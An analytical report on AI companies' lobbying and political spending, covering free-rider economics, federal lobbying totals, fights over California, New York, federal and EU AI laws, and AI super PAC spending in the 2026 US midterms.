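Suppose a rule would be worth $2 billion to AI developers, and a lobbying office that costs $500,000 would raise the rule's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the lobbying brings the industry $2 million (0.1% of $2 billion), four times what it costs. But a developer that pays for the office alone receives only its own share of the benefit, so it profits only if that share is more than a quarter.

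| Developer's share of the benefit | Expected benefit | After paying for the lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $800,000 | +$300,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 | 0 |
| 20% | $400,000 | –$100,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | –$400,000 |

If one developer has 40% of the benefit and three others have 20% each, the largest will lobby and the others will receive $1.2 million between them without paying for any lobbying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. If the largest developer split into two equal companies, nobody would lobby, even though the industry would be just as big and the rule just as valuable.

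Absolute size matters too. If the rule were worth $20 billion and the office still cost $500,000, a share of just over 2.5% would be enough to justify the expense. As the AI industry grows, more developers should therefore find it worthwhile to lobby, even if none of them increases its share.

A developer's share of the benefit can be very different from its share of the industry's revenue. A rule on frontier models would barely affect the businesses that bring in most of Alphabet's revenue, so OpenAI could have just as much at stake. Alphabet's advantage comes from the size of the whole company, not of its AI division, because it already has lobbyists for its other businesses. If adding an AI rule to their work costs only $100,000, a company needs just over 5% of the benefit to make lobbying worthwhile.

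Free riding is not a problem when a decision affects only one company. In the example, lobbying would then pay if the decision were worth more than $500 million to that company. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so three days without sales would cost Anthropic more than $500 million in revenue. It has reason to worry about this, since its models went offline in June after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

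### Sharing the cost

Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying. If ten developers, each with a tenth of the benefit, form an association, each pays $50,000 for an expected benefit of $200,000. A developer lobbying alone would have to pay the full $500,000, which is more than it could expect to gain.

But each would do even better by staying out. If one developer leaves, it saves $50,000, and the other nine pay about $56,000 each, still a bargain. If too many reason this way, the association collapses. Olson argues that many associations survive because they also offer things only members can have, such as information and business contacts. Companies join for these, and their fees also pay for the lobbying.

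*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) suggests that the cost of starting to lobby helps explain why many small firms belong to associations but do not lobby themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce advertised that 96% of its members had 100 employees or fewer. It is the largest lobbying client in LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, with over $1.4 billion in reported spending across all years on file.

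Technology associations spend far less on lobbying than their industry's largest companies. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying and NetChoice spent $60,000, while Meta spent almost $6 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The Data Center Coalition is growing quickly, but it spent only about 6% as much as Meta in the first quarter, when its spending reached a record $420,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

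An association also has to ask for something its members can agree on. It can help small developers get tax breaks for data centres, which large developers want too, but it is much less useful to small developers when they want a rule that would help them at large developers' expense. The members that pay most of the budget probably have the most influence over what the association asks for.

An investor with stakes in many start-ups can also overcome free riding, because it receives some of the benefit each of them gets from a rule. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with such stakes, spent $1.3 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, including on open-source AI, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less that quarter. Some of Andreessen Horowitz's spending went on digital assets and financial technology,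 but the start-ups' interests clearly have more support in Washington than their own filings show.

### Which firms lobby

In *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation* (2008), the economist Matilde Bombardini added a fixed cost of lobbying to a standard model of how industries obtain tariffs, so that only firms above a certain size lobby. In the model, an industry with a few very large firms therefore lobbies more than one with the same output spread among medium-sized firms. Bombardini tested the model on American campaign contributions, and Kerr and colleagues note that it fitted the pattern of tariffs across industries better than earlier models did.

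Kerr and colleagues matched lobbying disclosure reports with the accounts of 3,260 publicly traded American firms from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% lobbied in any of the nine years, even though the sample left out private companies, which are mostly smaller. On average, firms that lobbied had about four times the sales and three and a half times the employees of firms that did not.

Among firms that lobbied, size was a weaker predictor of how much they spent. Lobbying spending had a correlation of 0.28 with sales and 0.19 with employment, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Fixed costs would produce this pattern, because they keep small firms from lobbying but do not make firms that already lobby spend in proportion to their sales.

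A firm that lobbied in one year also had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. Start-up costs could explain this persistence. In the earlier example, suppose that $400,000 of the $500,000 goes on setting up the office and $100,000 on running it. If a developer counts only the first year's benefit, it must receive more than 25% of that benefit for starting to be worthwhile, but only more than 5% for continuing to be. Persistence could also arise because some firms have more at stake than others. Kerr and colleagues used several statistical models to separate the two explanations and found that having lobbied before did itself make firms more likely to lobby.

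The economists also tested how firms responded when the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let American firms hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. In a smaller group of firms likely to care about the limit, the share lobbying on immigration rose from 6% to 12% in a year, according to the economists' summary for VoxEU. Nearly all the response came from firms already lobbying on other subjects. Firms without lobbyists mostly did not start lobbying on immigration, even if they depended heavily on the visas. Among firms already lobbying, the response depended on how important the visas were to their business, not on how much they had previously spent on lobbying.

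AI has drawn more new organisations into lobbying than the visa limit did. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, as disputes over data centres, copyright and AI safety grew. The fixed costs of lobbying evidently don't keep out every small organisation. A start-up can hire an outside lobbying firm that already knows the officials, though it still has to teach the firm what it wants.

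Mergers provide a more direct test of whether size itself increases lobbying. In the example, two developers that each get 20% of the benefit would not lobby separately, but they would if they merged. *Political Power and Market Power*, by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, combines records of American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying and campaign contributions. It compares spending before and after mergers, and also uses waves of mergers across whole industries, which one company's political plans are unlikely to cause. Lobbying rose after mergers, but the evidence that campaign contributions rose was weaker. Some of the extra lobbying could be aimed at getting a merger approved, though that would explain a temporary rise better than a lasting one.

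### Small effects and high returns

Lobbying can be very profitable even if it rarely changes a law. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed 538 proposed energy policies through the US Congress of 2007–08, which enacted 45 of them (8.4%). Kang tracked each policy separately because bills often combine several unrelated policies, and a policy from a failed bill may pass as part of another.

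Lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points on average. This was partly because groups lobbied against each other, which cancelled about 20% of the direct effect, and partly because the direct effect was small. A group with no opponents would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, so a change of that size was worth about $6 million. Kang estimates average returns on lobbying of 137% to 152%.

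These returns go to whole coalitions. Kang sorted the major firms and associations into four groups, such as coal and renewable energy, and assumed that each group's members worked together. A firm with a tenth of its group's benefit would receive about $600,000 from that $3 million campaign and would lose heavily if it paid for the campaign alone. Disclosure reports do not give spending on each policy, so the estimates also rely on Kang's assumption that groups spend until the last dollar only just pays for itself. If so, high average returns do not mean that a company would profit from lobbying more than it already does.

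Lobbying had a much larger effect on one prominent bill. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman-Markey bill, a proposal to limit American greenhouse gas emissions that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. They used a prediction market, where people bet on future events, to estimate how much each firm stood to gain or lose, then compared this with how much the firm spent on lobbying. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points, and firms earned average returns of more than 400% on their lobbying spending.

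The two results differ partly because they cover different kinds of bills. More than 70% of Kang's policies never reached the floor of the House or Senate, and no realistic amount of lobbying would have got most of them enacted. Waxman-Markey had a real chance of passing, and its opponents needed to stop it at only one stage. The best-known AI safety bills are more like Waxman-Markey, so Kang's average probably understates what developers can achieve by opposing them.

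### What developers spend

More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is only about 2.4% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList gives for all federal lobbying. Many of the lobbyists in Public Citizen's count presumably also worked on several other subjects.

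Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, while Alphabet spent $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The quarterly figures below are in millions of dollars. Most of the late 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), but Anthropic's is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). Meta's latest figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

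| Company | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | Axios; Gold |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – | Axios |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | – | 2.7 | – | Axios |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | 1.3 | – | Axios; Issue One |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | – | Axios; Washington Examiner |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – | Axios |

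Issue One reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than Axios reports for Google. Munis notes that Alphabet reports its lobbying through several subsidiaries, so Axios may have counted fewer of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). This was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The total seems to exceed Meta's $5.9 million, but they may not be comparable. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, whereas Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted some fees twice by adding outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which should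 already include those fees, as LegiList explains. If POGO's third-quarter total is too high by the same proportion, the three companies spent about $5.4 million, which is less than Meta spent.

Smaller developers spend more on lobbying relative to their revenue. The next table compares third-quarter revenue with Issue One's lobbying figures for the second quarter, the latest that give a separate amount for each company.

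| Developer | Lobbying, Q2 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $5.3m | $127.6bn | $42 |
| Meta | $6.0m | $64.6bn | $93 |
| Anthropic | $1.97m | $17.0bn | $116 |
| OpenAI | $1.2m | $10bn | $120 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were growing fast, so using second-quarter revenue would make their ratios of lobbying to revenue even higher. The difference is much greater by headcount, with Anthropic spending about $370 per employee on lobbying and Alphabet $27. Alphabet has 7.5 times Anthropic's revenue but spends only 2.7 times as much on lobbying, which fits the evidence from Kerr and colleagues that lobbying does not rise in proportion to size. But Anthropic was also in serious disputes with the government, and four companies are too few to tell whether size or those disputes explain the difference.

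Even OpenAI spends only about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it earns. It could easily afford to match Meta's lobbying budget, so a lack of useful work for extra lobbyists is a more likely constraint than a lack of money.

### What the reports leave out

Federal lobbying reports list the subjects, and often the bills, that a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or which side it took. Meta's reports cover children's online safety and privacy as well as AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its $5.9 million went to AI. Anthropic presumably spent nearly all of its lobbying money on AI. Meta therefore outspent Anthropic on AI by less than the totals suggest, if at all.

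The reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed some of the most important AI laws. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a company generally do not have to register as its lobbyists. A chief executive who meets with the president a few times a year may therefore never appear in the reports. The law also does not count advertising, research grants or election spending as lobbying.

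The number of lobbyists is also an imperfect measure of lobbying, because it doesn't account for how much time each lobbyist spends on a company's business. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, but 31 of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the companies.

### What the companies ask for

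In the second quarter of 2026, Meta lobbied on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, and Anthropic on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter rules, says Meta also tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy.

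Some of Anthropic's lobbying concerned only Anthropic. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", as Axios notes. Anthropic spent $210,000 in its first year of lobbying, by the Washington Examiner's count, and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. This record spending did not protect it from the export controls that followed in June, though Anthropic might have fared worse without it.

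The companies also lobby against one another. Anthropic supports strict limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell more of them there. The GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to serve American buyers before foreign ones. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia tripled its lobbying spending to $1.9 million and Anthropic's reached $1 million. If all that money had gone on chip exports, the total would have been $2.9 million, but Nvidia's side would have been ahead by only $0.9 million. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. Nvidia's higher spending may not have been decisive, because the Trump administration already favoured chip exports.

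Some AI companies favour more oversight, as POGO notes, and in Illinois OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills on disasters caused by AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A better criticism would be that even the companies that want regulation prefer rules they can easily follow.

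The companies sometimes want the same thing. In autumn 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, so that they could slow AI development together without breaking rules against collusion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Officials have more reason to suspect the largest companies the more those companies agree, and the accusation is hard to refute because a real safety agreement and a cartel would both reduce competition.

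### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess these models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue over severe harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported it.

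The largest companies had failed to persuade the legislature to reject the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it focused on the most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous. Start-up investors, some academics and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had also urged him to reject it, so it is unclear how much the large companies' opposition contributed.

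A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In the quarter when Newsom signed the law, Meta spent almost six times as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying. Federal spending is a poor measure of lobbying effort in California, but the companies with the most political money clearly did not have the power to block the law.

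Here too, other factors explain the result better than Anthropic's support does. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency rules much like those in SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies disliked most, including the special liability for disasters. Several leading developers already published safety policies, so complying would require little extra work. Although opponents of SB 1047 failed to prevent a law, they had already won much of the argument over its contents.

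David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which means steering public policy to serve an industry rather than the public. A company can do this by supporting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. SB 53 is a poor example of this, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

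New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and their associations lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

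The smaller fines matter less than they seem to. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Meta takes in $3 million about every six minutes and $30 million in about an hour. Removing the ban was a much more valuable concession, because the ban could have delayed a product worth billions. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law.

Hochul had her own reasons to prefer California's approach. Developers would find it easier to follow similar rules in both states, and President Trump had just threatened to sue states over AI laws he considered excessive. Developers of any size would have asked for much the same changes, but large ones could more easily keep people working on the bill during the six months between its passage and Hochul's signature.

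### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws, would spare developers from fighting AI bills one state at a time. It was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists*, from the advocacy group Tech Oversight, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, partly because there was no federal standard to replace them.

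The largest spenders on lobbying failed to win a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their own laws, and groups that normally have little to do with AI policy, such as children's advocates and musicians, feared losing state protections. The companies' allies had also asked for a lot, since ten years is a very long time in AI. Anthropic opposed the ban too, but its opposition can hardly explain such a lopsided vote. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

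The companies had more success with the president. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress or the courts. Trump's advisers had their own reasons for wanting to preempt state laws, including competition with China, and might have pursued this without any lobbying.

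Congress had still not given the companies what they wanted by spring 2026, when Tech Oversight described them as pushing for blanket preemption. In October, after another increase in lobbying, POGO found that the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half meant to reduce harm from the technology.

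Companies did better in these American contests when one person could decide. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul obtained a weaker RAISE Act, and Trump signed the order on state laws. In contrast, both state legislatures passed bills that the largest companies disliked, and the Senate rejected preemption almost unanimously. A large company may find it easier to persuade one official than a hundred senators. But governors and presidents may also worry more than legislators about driving businesses away, and they would worry even if no one lobbied them.

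### The EU AI Act

A small developer had one of the clearest effects on the European Union's AI Act. In late 2023, as negotiators were finishing the law, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with voluntary codes of conduct. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued against strict rules. Mistral was only a few months old and had a few dozen employees, but the French government saw it as a national champion that could compete with American companies. Mistral's influence came from being one of the largest developers in France, even though it was much smaller than Google.

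The large American developers had wanted lighter rules too. OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final act does not do so. But neither the start-ups nor the American companies avoided binding rules. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, among other duties, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the lighter duties, which suits both Mistral and Meta.

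The European Parliament had insisted on binding rules, and the success of ChatGPT had made it hard to leave models like the one behind it out of the law. It is not surprising that companies couldn't remove the rules, since three governments, including those of the EU's two largest economies, could only soften the final text.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, but Meta still has to obey the act.

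## Election spending by AI companies and their owners

Campaign money can influence who gets elected, whereas lobbyists have to work with whoever is in office. Companies pay for their own lobbying, but much of the AI money in the US midterm elections of November 2026 came from the personal fortunes of founders, executives and investors.

### How the money reaches an election

Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress, but a company can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects money from employees and passes it on to candidates. Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, and the law caps each employee's contribution at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Such a PAC can give each candidate at most $5,000 per election, however many employees contribute,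 so having a large staff is little help.

Super PACs have no such limits. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (FEC), companies and individuals have been able to spend unlimited amounts on advertisements for or against a candidate, provided they do not coordinate with the candidate. A super PAC pools this money and must report its donors and spending to the FEC.

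Donors who want to stay anonymous can give to a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that need not name its donors. If the non-profit passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the non-profit as its donor. Campaigners call this "dark money". According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, elections cannot be the non-profit's primary activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on them.

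Some advertisements help a candidate without counting towards that limit. Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI regulation, ran one that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards. Because the advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, the tax authorities may not treat it as political activity.

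Super PACs can also obscure where their money goes. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. It adds that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

### Company money and personal fortunes

AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The centre campaigns for stricter rules on political money. Its total combines gifts from companies, which depend on the company's resources, with gifts from individuals, which depend on personal wealth.

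Leading the Future's best-known donors are individuals. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved. The Brockmans' gift did not come from OpenAI's budget, although news reports often describe the network as linked to OpenAI.

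How much a founder can give depends on the company's market value and the founder's share of it. Someone who owns 1% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion has $12.5 billion on paper, so a $25 million gift would take 0.2% of that. Revenue and headcount don't matter directly. Owners can also give for reasons unrelated to the company, and employees can support their employer's opponents. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic funded Dream NYC, a group allied with OpenAI's opponents in these elections.

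Elon Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October, according to *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). That is almost four times what all the AI-focused super PACs spent on congressional candidates. Musk owns the AI developer xAI through SpaceX, but most of his fortune comes from rockets and cars, and he was supporting a party rather than an AI policy. Much of the money went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Senate race in Texas.

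Anthropic donated $20 million of its own money to Public First Action in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) confirmed the $40 million total. This total equals about five hours of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

None of the $40 million can be used to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic did not mention this when it announced the first gift, and many newspapers assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer notes that, until then, Public First had benefited from seeming to have a very rich company behind its campaigns.

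A donor's restricted gift can still indirectly support campaigns, because a non-profit must keep its election spending below half of its total spending. A non-profit with $40 million in unrestricted gifts could spend just under $20 million on elections. If it then received another $40 million for education only, it could spend nearly all of the first $40 million on elections and stay within the limit. There is no evidence that Public First Action went this far, and tax rules may hold it to a lower share.

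Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees donated more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, including $1 million from Amodei, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC that does not focus on AI.

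### The networks and what they spent

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. It works through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It is modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry political network that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly politicians in both parties and punish hostile ones.

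Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also has a super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its non-profit, Public First Action, wants more openness from developers about their models, limits on AI chip exports, and rules against the most serious risks, such as AI-enabled biological weapons. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

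Meta spent company money and focused on state elections. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had added two more committees, one for each party, and planned to spend $65 million in all. Totals for congressional races leave out this state spending, so they understate Meta's political spending.

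Several smaller groups also took part. Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans who favoured AI. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together campaigned against politicians it considered too close to the industry. Gage calls the last two populists because they care more about who controls AI than about catastrophic risks.

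News reports often put tech spending in these elections at $250 million, but that figure combines AI with cryptocurrency. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency part at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage, using a different tracker, reports $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups.

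Supporters of regulation therefore outspent the industry side on candidates by about 60%. Few people would have predicted this in the spring, when Transformer questioned whether Public First was a "paper tiger". Leading the Future started with $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. Even if it provided all of the industry side's $27.9 million, that spending and the remaining balance add up to less than half of the original sum. Some of the $100 million may have been pledged but not received, and the network also had costs besides advertising for and against candidates.

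Google and Microsoft are not among the largest donors in Gage's guide, although both have far more revenue and employees than Anthropic. Wealthy people with strong views on AI regulation, and a company that wanted more regulation, mattered more to these networks than the biggest developers did.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between the two networks was over the Democratic primary held in Manhattan on 23 June 2026 to choose a successor to Congressman Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a candidate and state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. By February, the group had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional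 Race* (2026).

According to The Intercept's analysis of federal records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks eventually spent $21.3 million supporting and attacking Bores, or 42% of their spending on primaries that year. More than $8.1 million went on attacks, which leaves about $13 million for support. Other totals are higher because they include allied groups. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) counted $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

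Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future could count this as a success, since the politician it had attacked lost. Asked about the result, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework for AI. The attacks may have made little difference. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had put $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent on all its attacks.

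Supporters of Bores argue that the attacks helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credits a backlash against the attacks. However, groups that supported Bores also spent at least $13 million making him better known. A little-known candidate would probably have risen in the polls with that much advertising even without the attacks, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the backlash helped.

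The evidence of a backlash is stronger among donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, bringing its total to more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's super PACs. If they were right, Leading the Future's $8.1 million attack helped its opponents raise money.

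Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks both sides failed. Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, and Public First did not get the prominent champion it wanted. His account of the policy result is the most convincing, because the two leading candidates largely agreed on AI. The race may still have frightened other politicians, who may notice only that Bores wrote an AI law, faced millions of dollars in attacks and lost.

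### What happened in November

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the share going to competitive races at nearly three-quarters, but it also counted cryptocurrency money, including more than $64 million for the Ohio Senate race alone.

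Campaigners quoted by Sledge think the companies had discovered how unpopular they were. Voters were angry about data centres, and candidates in close races had good reason not to want the industry's help. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The AI money in White's race-by-race results, without the cryptocurrency spending in the same races, was as follows.

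| Race | AI money | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1m | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1.0m | For Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 | For Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | For Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Lost in November |
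| North Carolina, 1st District | $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $1.6m | For Manny Rutinel (Democrat) or against his opponent | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 | For Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Won |

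About $7.6 million of this money was on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side. White's combined figures for the competitive races called by the morning after the election were $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but the losing side's total falls below $11 million without the cryptocurrency money in Ohio. Some of the AI money in the table also achieved its immediate purpose. For example, Leading the Future helped Buckhout win a primary, although she lost in November.

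More than half of the money spent on losing candidates went to Graham. The industry was usually cautious but made an exception for her, which *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) attributes to its desperation to keep its allies. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have contributed to Graham's loss in a state that usually elects Republicans, but Kansas also elected a Democratic senator, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there.

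Candidates' party explains the results better than whether the industry side or the safety side backed them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Among the 17 best-known candidates that Gage and White list as having support from AI groups, all five Democrats won and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. Party alone would have correctly predicted 16 of these 17 results, compared with at most 12 for backing alone. In Florida's 25th District, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First.

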